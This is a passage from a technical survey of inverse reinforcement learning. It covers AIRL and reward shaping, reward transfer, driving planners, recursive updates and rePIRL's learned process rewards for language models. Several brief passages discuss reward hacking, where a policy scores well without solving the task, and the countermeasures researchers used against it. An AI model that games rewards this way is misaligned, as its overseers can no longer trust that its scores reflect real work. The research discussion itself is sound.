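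D(s, a) = exp(f_θ(s, a)) / (exp(f_θ(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where f_θ is a learned function and π(a|s) is the policy's known probability of choosing action a in state s. AIRL uses rewards instead of costs, so a high f_θ marks a desirable action. The policy's reward for a step is

log D − log(1 − D) = f_θ(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Adding this up over a trajectory and averaging over the policy's runs gives total reward plus action entropy, the same kind of objective that guided cost learning uses to train its policy.

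In the earlier example of 100 Gaussian steps, a trajectory-level discriminator multiplied the gradient by about 4 × 10^−18. For a single step, the factor is about 0.40. Single steps also provide more training examples. Fifty demonstrations of 100 steps each give a trajectory classifier 50 positive examples and a step classifier 5,000, although neighboring steps are not independent.

### The optimum is an advantage function

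When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Then exp(f_θ(s, a)) equals the expert's action probability π_E(a|s), so

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a).

The second equality holds for an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model. A, the advantage, measures how good an action is compared with the expert's prospects in that state. If the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, V(s) is log Z(s), the log partition function for the rest of the trajectory. GAN-GCL learns a single constant for log Z, whereas AIRL has to learn a separate normalizing term for every state.

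Training a new policy on the advantage in the original environment reproduces the expert. But the advantage is only the expert's policy in another form, so it may mislead an agent once the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues derived the same quantity for guided cost learning.

### When the step-level gradient is correct

Importance weights on whole trajectories correct for every difference between the policy and the model, including differences in which states they visit. AIRL gives up part of this correction. In its gradient, each step in the pool of expert and policy data has the weight

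exp(f_θ) / (½ exp(f_θ) + ½ π(a|s)).

Let ρ(s) be how often the policy visits state s. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by ρ(s) turns the numerator into ρ(s) · exp(f_θ(s, a)). The likelihood gradient requires how often the model visits s and takes a. Fu and colleagues note in their proof that the two agree when the policy is already optimal for the current reward.

Suppose the expert passes through a doorway in 30 percent of runs. Under the current reward, the model would pass through it in 50 percent, but the policy does not yet match the model and passes through in only 10 percent. Assume that f_θ matches the policy's action probabilities inside the doorway. The likelihood gradient for the reward there is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the reward should fall. AIRL's gradient is ½(0.3 − 0.1) = +0.1, so the reward rises. Once the policy matches the model, AIRL's gradient becomes ½(0.3 − 0.5)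 = −0.1, which has the correct sign and is half the size of the likelihood gradient.

Gleave and Toyer give a stricter version of the proof, which requires deterministic dynamics, no discounting, and an f_θ that is already the advantage function for some reward. Nothing guarantees that the last condition holds during training, so they treat the result as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as proof that it converges. They also point out that people routinely use AIRL in discounted tasks, where the match with the likelihood no longer holds.

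### Reward shaping and disentangled rewards

To obtain a reward that works elsewhere, AIRL has to separate what the expert wants from how the environment behaves. The difficulty is reward shaping, the addition of differences in a state function Φ that can make a reward easier or harder to learn from. With a discount factor γ, the shaped reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policy, so we cannot tell from demonstrations in one environment which potential function Φ, if any, a learned reward contains.

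Shaping is harmless as long as the reward is computed from the state that actually follows, but it becomes harmful when the reward depends on the action and encodes the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. Returning from A gives a reward of 1 and returning from B gives −1, so the best policy always chooses a. A shaped version gives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and 0 for the return, which produces the same policy. If the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B, the shaped reward is still higher for a, and an agent trained on it loses 1 on every round trip instead of gaining 1.

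Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. They prove that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. Conversely, if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment meets a condition called decomposability, a learned state-only reward that explains the expert is disentangled.

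Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. In a deterministic environment, a state-only reward can contain shaping only if the potential Φ has the same value at all states reachable from a given state in one step. Linked states must then have the same Φ, so if the dynamics are decomposable, Φ is constant and shaping changes the reward only by a constant.

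Gleave and Toyer show that a very simple environment can fail the condition. On a grid colored like a checkerboard, where every action moves the agent to a neighboring cell, each move leads to a cell of the other color, so cells of different colors are never linked. Suppose we add 1 to the reward in every white cell and subtract 1 in every black cell. All runs of the same length from a given starting cell then receive the same changes in reward, so no demonstration can reveal them. If the true reward is 1 in one black cell and 0 elsewhere, an agent that later gains the ability to stand still should stay in that cell. Under the altered reward, it will stay in a white cell instead. Demonstrations from an expert who could also stand still would have ruled out the altered reward, because standing still links all the cells.

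### Splitting the discriminator

A discriminator with a purely state-based f_θ could not represent the advantage, which depends on the action. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward they want to keep, and h absorbs the shaping. With deterministic dynamics and a state-only true reward r, the advantage has the same form:

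A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Under decomposability, matching the two expressions forces g to equal r and h to equal V, each up to a constant. After training, the program discards h and uses g to train new policies.

This recovery result requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that the dynamics be deterministic and decomposable, and that training reach the global optimum. Gleave and Toyer stress that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching that optimum. In a random environment, two actions may lead to the same next state with different probabilities and have different advantages, in which case no function of s and s′ can reproduce both. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard MuJoCo tasks are.

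Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. When they replaced the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still produced the optimal policy, but the other reward produced a policy that did barely better than random actions.

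If the transitions were random, as the description suggests, the theorem does not cover this success. A more general equation in Gleave and Toyer's proof can explain it. For state-only rewards, the average of Φ over the next state must be the same for every action in a state. Four actions give three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown values of Φ. With randomly drawn transition probabilities, almost certainly only a constant Φ satisfies them all.

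### Results on the original tasks

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAN-GCL and with Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning on simulated control tasks. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The table shows the mean score over five runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
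| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Adversarial imitation | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, unrestricted reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

Fu and colleagues say that a discriminator over whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. GAN-GCL, which uses such a discriminator, does worse than AIRL and adversarial imitation on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to run forward. On a scale from 0 for a random policy, which has a raw score of −108.1, to 100 for the expert, GAN-GCL reaches 35, AIRL 82 and adversarial imitation 89. On Swimmer, GAN-GCL is barely better than random actions, which score −11.5.

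AIRL and adversarial imitation perform about equally well overall, so learning a reward did not make imitation noticeably worse. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowers the score only slightly on Swimmer but halves it on Half-Cheetah. These scores measure how well the policy imitates the expert in the original environment, not whether the reward is reusable.

### Results after the environment changed

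Fu and colleagues tested the learned rewards by training new policies on them in altered environments. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the wall moved between training and testing so that the old route was blocked. Only AIRL with a reward that depended solely on the state consistently produced policies that reached the goal. Rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old path.

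In the other task, they shrank and disabled two of the Ant's front legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one trained on state-only AIRL's reward scored 130.3. Policies trained on GAN-GCL's rewards scored −43.4 with the state-only restriction and −44.8 without it. The policy that adversarial imitation had learned on the intact Ant scored −58.8 when they transferred it directly. State-only AIRL's score was thus about halfway between those of the transferred policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The Ant trained on its reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations.

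This was a harder test of reuse than the 2016 pouring task, because the robot's body changed as well. In the pouring task, a policy retrained on the finished cost delivered only 34 percent of the almonds. But the setting here was easier in other ways, with a simulated expert, a compact state and no camera images. The state-only restriction clearly mattered, since AIRL failed both transfer tests without it. The restriction was not enough for GAN-GCL, which had already learned poorly on the intact Ant.

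### What the comparison does not test

GAN-GCL's scores are weak evidence of how the 2016 robot system would have performed. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a general policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, to train every method's policy on these tasks. Guided cost learning had instead used local linear controllers with fitted dynamics, along with two penalties on the cost. Each TRPO update on Ant used 10,000 time steps, the same number as 20 full rounds of guided cost learning on the 100-step peg task.

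The 2016 components might not have helped on these benchmarks. Gleave and Toyer observe that the cost function and penalties particularly suit tasks with a goal to reach, and a running Ant has no final position. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) chose TRPO over guided cost learning's optimizer because they considered traffic too complicated for the time-varying linear dynamics it fits. The Ant results show that trajectory-level classification worked badly with this optimizer and amount of data, but no experiment here compares AIRL with the complete 2016 method on the same task.

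The discriminators differed in architecture as well as input length. In the continuous control tasks, AIRL's reward term g was a linear function, and only the shaping term h was a neural network. GAN-GCL used a network with two layers of 32 units. A linear reward is less able to fit accidental details of the demonstrations, which may have helped it transfer.

Fu and colleagues also had to deal with forgetting: a reward trained against the current policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which, they explain, makes the final reward hard to optimize from scratch. They therefore trained the discriminators of both AIRL and GAN-GCL on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. This is a shorter version of the sample pool used in guided cost learning.

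### How the transfer claim has held up

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) argue in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that adversarially learned rewards depend on the training policy as well as on the dynamics, because the discriminator loses its ability to judge the poor policies from early in training. They average over discriminators from throughout training and limit how much information the reward's inputs contain about the next state. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, this gave higher returns than earlier adversarial methods and did not require a state-only reward.

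The state-only assumption excludes many ordinary preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says AIRL's assumptions rarely hold in economics, because people's benefit usually depends on what they choose. For example, buying a car costs a household money, so its reward depends on that action. When the reward depends on actions, the split between g and h is no longer unique.

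Gleave and Toyer describe another problem, caused by episodes that end early. Because AIRL does not learn a reward for the time after an episode ends, many implementations in effect set that reward to zero. If the learned reward is positive at every step, the agent learns to keep the episode going, whether or not the reward describes the task. In Hopper, where a simulated robot must avoid falling, a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent behavior. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

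In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute the poor transfer found in several studies of AIRL to the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it, not to AIRL's framework. They also replace decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Using random matrix theory, they show that large, randomly drawn transition matrices satisfy this condition with high probability.

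The rank condition is too weak to guarantee transfer. It holds whenever the expert can get from any state to any other. This includes the checkerboard grid when the expert takes each action with nonzero probability, even though the bonuses on white and black cells are undetectable there. The proof averages the shaping equation over the expert's actions, but the equation must hold for each action separately. Averaging removes the differences between actions, which identify the reward. The proof then solves the averaged equation as if the learned and true rewards were already equal. The random-matrix result therefore does not establish that AIRL's reward transfers in large environments.

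Their experiments are more convincing than the theorem. The experiments covered five pairs of training and target environments, three with mazes and two with altered Ants, using five random seeds. The best results came from learning the reward with proximal policy optimization, which uses only fresh runs from the current policy, and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses old runs. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in all five pairs, whereas rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proposes a hybrid training method to improve transfer.

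AIRL's transfer result thus appears to be repeatable on mazes and Ants, given a suitable training algorithm, but this does not show that AIRL can recover what an expert wants in general. Training can also be unstable. Wang and colleagues added hand-designed rewards for events such as collisions and successful lane changes to improve and stabilize AIRL in simulated traffic. Ishihara (2026), in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, still describes the adversarial training as prone to instability.

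Retraining tests cannot fully distinguish a bad reward from a failure to optimize a good one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) compares two reward functions directly, using a distance that is unaffected by shaping and requires no policy training. The distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in unseen environments. This distance can be computed in simulation, where the true reward is available, but not when a person demonstrates pouring almonds, because the person's true reward is unknown.

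Demonstrations from different environments can remove the underlying ambiguity, unlike additional demonstrations from the same environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results showing that two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough. Their method first tries each available environment in turn, then has the expert demonstrate next in the one expected to reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. Its guarantees assume a finite number of states, a reward that is linear in known features and an expert whose degree of randomness is known.

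Reward transfer is harder when the goal changes along with the dynamics. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) say it is unreliable when a new task combines dynamics and a goal that never occurred together in the demonstrations. Their method learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal, and it outperformed earlier transfer methods on simulated control and assistive-robot tasks. It needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task, as well as a few expert states from the new task.

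## Reusing the estimator in planners, recursive methods and language models

AIRL removed the weights on whole trajectories. Other researchers started from Finn and colleagues' estimator and changed where the samples came from or how they updated the cost.

### Drawing trajectories from a tree search

A planner can take the place of the trained policy. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state s and estimates a return Q(s, a), the total reward that follows, for each action a that it has explored. Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these estimates into a sampler for cars that have to cooperate, for example when one merges into moving traffic. The planner picks an action with probability

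π(a|s) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c·Q(s, a′)), summed over the explored actions a′.

The constant c is set by experiment. With c = 1, two actions with returns of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen actions along a trajectory gives q(τ), and the trajectory's weight is exp(return)/q(τ), normalized as in guided cost learning. After each gradient step, the planner draws new trajectories under the updated reward, so the sampler adapts without policy training.

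The cars can choose from a continuous range of actions, but the formula normalizes only over the ones that the search tried. The weights do not correct for how likely the search was to try each action, so regions that the search explores densely count too heavily in Ẑ.

Kurzer and colleagues tested the method in six traffic scenarios, with 50 expert trajectories of 10.4 seconds in each. The planner itself generated the expert trajectories. They learned a linear reward and a small neural network, and compared both with a reward they had tuned by hand over many days. The average distance to the three nearest expert trajectories stopped improving at 1.98 meters for the linear reward and 1.30 meters for the network. On average, these distances were 0.39 and 1.06 meters shorter than with the hand-tuned reward. The cars also reached their desired speed in 46 percent more of the cases, but their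 desired lane in 5 percent fewer. In one scenario the linear reward caused collisions in 5 percent more of the runs.

These results are stronger evidence about the reward than a trained policy's success would be, because the planner computes each decision anew from the current reward. However, the test covers only the training scenarios and uses the same planner that produced the demonstrations.

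### Comparing short stretches of a trajectory

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the importance weights but shortened the trajectories. At each time step, their method compares the expert with a planner over the next K steps only. It draws control sequences from a Gaussian distribution around the current plan and simulates each one. For a single control with noise variance σ², the weight of a sequence is

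w ∝ exp(−S/λ − Σ u_k·v_k/σ²), summed over the K steps,

where S is the learned cost of the simulated states, λ is a constant, u_k is the planned control and v_k the sampled one. The second term comes from dividing two Gaussian densities, one centered on zero control and the other on the plan. The method uses these weights twice, to estimate the cost gradient and to average the sampled sequences into a better plan.

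Shorter trajectories make the weights more even. With the earlier Gaussian example's offset of 0.3 standard deviations per step, the KL criterion requires two or three samples for 20 steps, about 90 for 100 steps, and about 3 × 10^19 for 1,000 steps.

Xu and colleagues varied the horizon K on Hopper, whose runs last 1,000 steps. With K = 5, the score leveled off at 1,100, compared with the expert's 3,222. With K = 20, it passed 3,000 in under a million steps of interaction and ended at 3,072. With K = 100, it ended at 3,083 but took more than ten million steps to pass 3,000. Unequal weights could explain this slowdown, but so could the extra simulation that longer horizons require for each decision.

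They also tested whether the cost could be reused by learning it without noise in the controls and then optimizing new behavior under strong noise. On the simulated walker, the new behavior scored 69 percent of the noise-free expert's return, close to the 72 percent that an expert scored under the same noise. f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state, scored 22 percent. On Ant, the learned cost led to a score of only 15 percent, though the expert under noise scored just 4 percent.

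This is better evidence of reuse than the pouring task provided, but the method needs a simulator it can restart from any state. Xu and colleagues also warn that local optimization may make the learned cost specific to the planner used to learn it.

### Candidate paths in place of the integral

A driver on a highway has few sensible options for the next five seconds. Two driving methods therefore replace the integral for Z with a sum over a list of candidate paths:

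Z ≈ Σ exp(R(τ_m)), summed over the candidates τ_1 to τ_M.

The reward R is linear in known features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other cars. The program generates the candidate paths once and stores their features, so each update only has to rescore them. Neither method divides by the generator's density, so the model describes a choice among the candidate paths.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined 11 target speeds with up to three lanes, giving at most 33 smooth paths per scene. They studied 100 drivers on a Californian highway and cut each driver's recording into 50 five-second pieces, using 35 for learning and 15 for testing. They measured error as the distance from the driver's actual position to the closest endpoint among the model's three most probable paths. This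 error averaged 2.07 meters with a separate reward for each driver and 2.68 meters with a shared one. Standard formulas for following cars and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 meters, but they produced only one path each, so their error was not the best of three.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how a biased Z can go unnoticed during training. Normally, the simulated neighbors braked when the driver cut in. When the researchers made the neighbors follow their recorded paths regardless, the training error fell slightly, from 1.57 to 1.53 meters, but the test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15. With the shared reward, the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17. They suggest that some realistic paths now ended in simulated collisions and so contributed too little to Z.

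A list of candidate paths can also omit the path the driver took. If no weighted average of the candidates' features matches the features of the driver's path, some set of reward weights scores that path above every candidate. Scaling up those weights then keeps raising the likelihood unless the weights are penalized. Both driving methods include such a penalty.

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses a more elaborate generator. It finds collision-free paths, smooths them so a car can follow them, and adds speed profiles close to the fastest feasible one. At a junction, it does this separately for yielding and for going first.

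Such a generator may produce many near-copies of one maneuver, so that maneuver would count many times in Z. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the feature space into bins and resample until each bin holds about the same number of paths. This departs from the original Z, which counts each combination of features once for every trajectory that produces it. Resampling still raised the log-likelihood of the test trajectories from −259 to −239 in free driving and from −557 to −516 in merging. The average position error fell from 0.26 to 0.21 meters in free driving but rose slightly in merging, from 0.067 to 0.072 meters.

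They also compared their method directly with guided cost learning on recorded traffic at roundabouts.

| Test | Wu and colleagues | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|
| Free driving, familiar roads | 0.21 m | 3.73 m |
| Free driving, new roads | 0.74 m | 46.70 m |
| Merging, familiar roads | 0.066 m | 1.53 m |
| Merging, new roads | 0.072 m | 4.69 m |
| Training time, free driving | 6 minutes | 40 minutes |

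The gap is huge, but Wu and colleagues' method had more knowledge of driving built in. It used four to six hand-chosen reward features and a generator with built-in knowledge of how cars move. The guided cost learning network had to learn its features from raw trajectories, and there were only 80 of these for free driving. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was too little data for a neural network. The experiment is good evidence for building in knowledge of driving when it is available, but it cannot show that an unweighted sum estimates Z better than a weighted one.

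Huang and colleagues use their reward only to rank generated candidates, and they leave open whether it could train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent could find a path that no generator would produce and that the reward has never scored.

### Updating the cost after every observation

Guided cost learning refits its cost on batches of stored trajectories. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) wanted to infer an opponent's aims during an encounter, such as those of a radar chasing a moving target. The term log Ẑ complicates this because it is the logarithm of a sum, so each new sample changes the influence of all the earlier ones.

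Their solution begins with the importance-sampling estimate but then replaces it with an upper bound. If all weights lie between two positive numbers a and b, the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality has a limit:

log[(1/M) Σ w_j] ≤ (1/M) Σ log w_j + log[(a + b)²/(4ab)].

Here log w_j = −c_θ(τ_j) − log q(τ_j), and q stays fixed while the cost changes. Minimizing the bound therefore means minimizing

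mean cost of the demonstrations − mean cost of the samples.

The method builds on guided cost learning but drops the importance weights, so it no longer uses the same estimator. The new loss gives every sample equal influence, which is right only when the sampler matches the current model. The bound can also be very loose. If costs range from 0 to 20 and q is constant, the bound's last term is 18.6.

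Because this loss is a plain sum, the program can process one expert observation and one sample at a time. It updates the parameters by

θ_i = θ_{i−1} − P_i · (g_demo − g_sample),

P_i = [(P_{i−1} + Q)^(−1) + H_demo − H_sample]^(−1).

The vectors g and matrices H contain the first and second derivatives of the cost with respect to θ. P acts as a learning rate that adapts to the curvature of the loss, and the small constant matrix Q keeps P from shrinking to zero. The update is a Newton step, similar to the update in a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.

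For a single parameter with the paper's starting values, P_0 = 0.01 and Q = 0.0001, a curvature difference H_demo − H_sample of 50 lowers P to 0.0067, which makes the step smaller. A difference of −50 raises P to 0.020. At −150, P becomes −0.020 and the step goes uphill. The formula allows this because the difference between two curvatures can have either sign.

Ghanem and colleagues ran each method 12 times on simulated control tasks. The table gives the average score over all training episodes, where 1 is the expert's score. ML-IRL is an earlier method that also compares average costs without importance weights.

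| Task | Recursive method | Guided cost learning | ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MountainCar | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

In the radar task, the recursive method averaged 925 and guided cost learning averaged 423. These averages include all episodes, so they favor fast learning, and we can't infer from them which method would have the best cost after long training. All the methods used the same sampling-based planner, so the guided cost learning baseline was not the complete 2016 system.

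The recursive method's gain probably comes from its Newton step. When Ghanem and colleagues gave the other methods one observation at a time, guided cost learning reached 0.10 on HalfCheetah and ML-IRL reached 0.14, both far below the recursive method. Since ML-IRL has a similar loss, neither the loss nor the frequent updates seem enough to explain the gain.

The Newton step takes a lot of computation for large networks. Ghanem and colleagues used two layers of 16 units for the control tasks. A cost function with 16,000 parameters, like the one for peg insertion in 2016, would require inverting a matrix of 256 million entries after every observation. Ghanem and colleagues propose approximations of the curvature that need less computation, but have not yet tested them.

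### Learning a reward for reasoning

Work on language models uses the full importance weight again, on much longer trajectories. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn a process reward model, which scores each token of a solution instead of only the final answer. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so the problem with random dynamics does not arise.

The expert solutions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. The policy is a smaller language model. For each batch of problems, training goes through four steps:

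1. The policy writes four solutions, or rollouts, per problem.
2. A checker marks the answers. Correct rollouts join the expert data, and only failed ones remain as samples.
3. The program weights the failed rollouts and updates the reward model, raising the reward of the expert data and lowering that of the failures.
4. The policy trains on the checker's verdict plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward.

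The program computes the weights as logarithms:

log w = r(τ) − Σ log π(a_t|s_t),

where r(τ) is the learned reward of the rollout and π(a_t|s_t) the policy's probability for each token. A softmax across the batch then exponentiates these numbers and divides by their sum, which gives exactly the self-normalized weights of guided cost learning. The logarithms prevent overflow. With an average log-probability of −0.8 per token, a rollout of 3,000 tokens would contribute a factor of e^2400, far beyond what a computer can store as an ordinary number.

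When computing the loss, Wu, Zhu and colleagues average the reward over the tokens of a rollout instead of summing it. They do this to discourage reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without solving the task. With a sum, a policy could collect more reward just by writing more. But with the average, the update is no longer the exact maximum-likelihood gradient, because a token in a 1,000-token solution counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token solution.

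Removing the correct rollouts from the samples is another departure. Z should include every solution the policy could write, but the program estimates it only from incorrect ones. The reward model therefore learns mainly what separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### How unequal the weights become

Working with logarithms does not make the weights more equal. Suppose two rollouts have the same length and the same learned reward, but the policy gives one a slightly lower average log-probability per token. The table shows how many times as much weight the less probable one receives.

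| Difference per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 150 | 10^13 |
| 0.05 | 150 | 7 × 10^10 | 10^65 |

With a difference of 0.05 over 500 tokens, one rollout takes practically all the weight, and the effective sample size is close to 1.

Length has a similar effect. Wu, Zhu and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter policy's entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 during training. If these are averages per token, 100 extra tokens lower a rollout's log-probability by about 11 at the end of training, which multiplies its weight by about 60,000. At the start of training, the factor would be about 10^35. The softmax also runs across a batch that can contain different problems, so a long failure on one problem can take nearly all the weight from failures on the others.

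In principle the learned reward could offset these differences, since all weights are equal once the policy matches the model. But the policy here trains mostly on the checker's verdict, with an entropy bonus of only 0.001, so further training does not move it closer to the model. A few long or improbable failures probably dominate many of the reward updates. Wu, Zhu and colleagues do not report the effective sample size, which would show whether they do.

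Their appendix tests the importance weights by comparing the full method with a version that makes additional policy updates instead. The full method did better on all the mathematics tests, and they conclude that the correction itself is necessary. But the two versions also differ in the number of policy updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. A version with equal weights and the same number of updates would. Even if the full method did better than that version, it would not prove that the weights estimate Z well, because concentrating on unusual failures might help for other reasons.

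### Accuracy and reuse

The main comparison is with the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the checker's verdict alone. Scores are the average percentage of problems solved across five mathematics tests and two coding tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, math | Qwen3-4B, math | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.4 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 34.0 |
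| Copying the expert solutions | 20.6 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 31.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7 | 38.4 | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 39.8 |

Copying the expert made both models worse, while learning a reward from the same solutions helped. This supports inferring a reward instead of imitating directly, at least when small models learn from a much stronger expert.

rePIRL's gain over outcome-reward training in mathematics is modest. Wu, Zhu and colleagues report a 2.8-point improvement for Qwen2.5-3B, but their main table shows 1.8. The larger figure may come from another table, where the individual scores for outcome-reward training average 30.7. About 1.3 of the 1.8 points come from AIME 2024, where rePIRL solved three of the 30 problems and outcome-reward training solved one. When they averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, the advantage shrank to 0.7 points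 for the 3B model and 1.2 for the 4B model.

Including correct rollouts in the expert data seems to matter a great deal. Without them, the 3B model's average fell to 31.7, the same as with the outcome reward alone, so the expert solutions and the weighted gradient gave no average advantage by themselves in that test. Wu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the correct rollouts made training more stable.

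They then removed the checker's verdict from the policy's reward and trained the 3B model on the learned reward alone. They report a 13.6 percent improvement on MATH-500 over the original model, which scored 46.0. The policy still benefited indirectly from the checker's verdicts if the reward model used them to sort rollouts.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues also tested reoptimization. They froze the finished reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on another set of mathematics problems, without telling it whether its answers were correct. The new policy improved substantially and performed about as well as one trained with the checker. The cost function learned for pouring failed this test in 2016, but here the new policy started from the same language model as the old one and worked on similar problems. The training also needed an extra penalty for badly formatted answers to limit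 reward hacking.

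## Learning rewards without importance weights

Guided cost learning needs importance weights because its sampler differs from the model. Other methods either bring the sampler close enough to the model for unweighted averages to work, or rewrite the problem to avoid summing over whole trajectories.

For a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, log Z is the highest value of entropy minus average cost that any policy can reach. The plain-average methods therefore let a nearly optimal policy π supply a substitute for log Z, and the loss becomes

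L ≈ mean cost of the demonstrations − average cost under π + entropy of π.

The substitute is lower than log Z by KL(π||p_θ), and training the policy reduces this gap. With the substitute, computing the gradient requires only unweighted averages over the demonstrations and over runs of π.

### Plain averages and a policy that lags

ML-IRL, one of the baselines in the tests of the recursive method, works this way. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward r_θ whose optimal policy π_θ makes the expert's actions most probable. Their expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, so the objection about lucky gambles does not apply. The derivative of the log-likelihood is

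E_expert[Σ γ^t · dr_θ/dθ] − E_{π_θ}[Σ γ^t · dr_θ/dθ],

where each sum runs over the steps of a trajectory and γ is the discount factor. Each round improves the policy by one step, draws one expert trajectory and one run of the new policy, and moves θ by a small multiple of the difference. The second average calls for runs of π_θ, the optimal policy for the current reward, but the program only has a policy that is still catching up.

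The three-trajectory world shows how much this can matter. Suppose A, B and C have costs 1, 2 and 4, the expert chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy still chooses each with probability 1/3.

| Trajectory | Exact gradient | Gradient from plain averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.105 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| C | 0.065 | −0.233 |

Every component of the plain-average gradient has the wrong sign. The model gives A too much probability, yet a descent step lowers A's cost further. With enough runs, importance weights would recover the exact gradient from the same data. The plain-average gradient doesn't depend on the costs here, so if the policy were frozen, A's cost would fall at a constant rate forever. The fall stops only because the policy chooses A more often as its cost drops, and the gradient changes sign once A's share of those choices passes 60 percent.

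The policy therefore has to learn faster than the reward. Zeng and colleagues bound the lag by

e_k ≤ γ · e_{k−1} + 2L · (size of the last change in θ),

where e_k is the largest error in the policy's Q-values after round k and L is a constant. Each policy step shrinks the old error by the factor γ, and each reward step adds a new one. If every reward step adds at most d, the lag settles at no more than d/(1 − γ), or 100d when γ is 0.99. Smaller reward steps reduce d. With a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink like 1/√K, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many rounds. The theorem assumes exact Q-values, which the program has to approximate in continuous tasks. It guarantees the best reward only if the reward is linear in its features. For a neural network, it guarantees only that the gradient becomes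 small.

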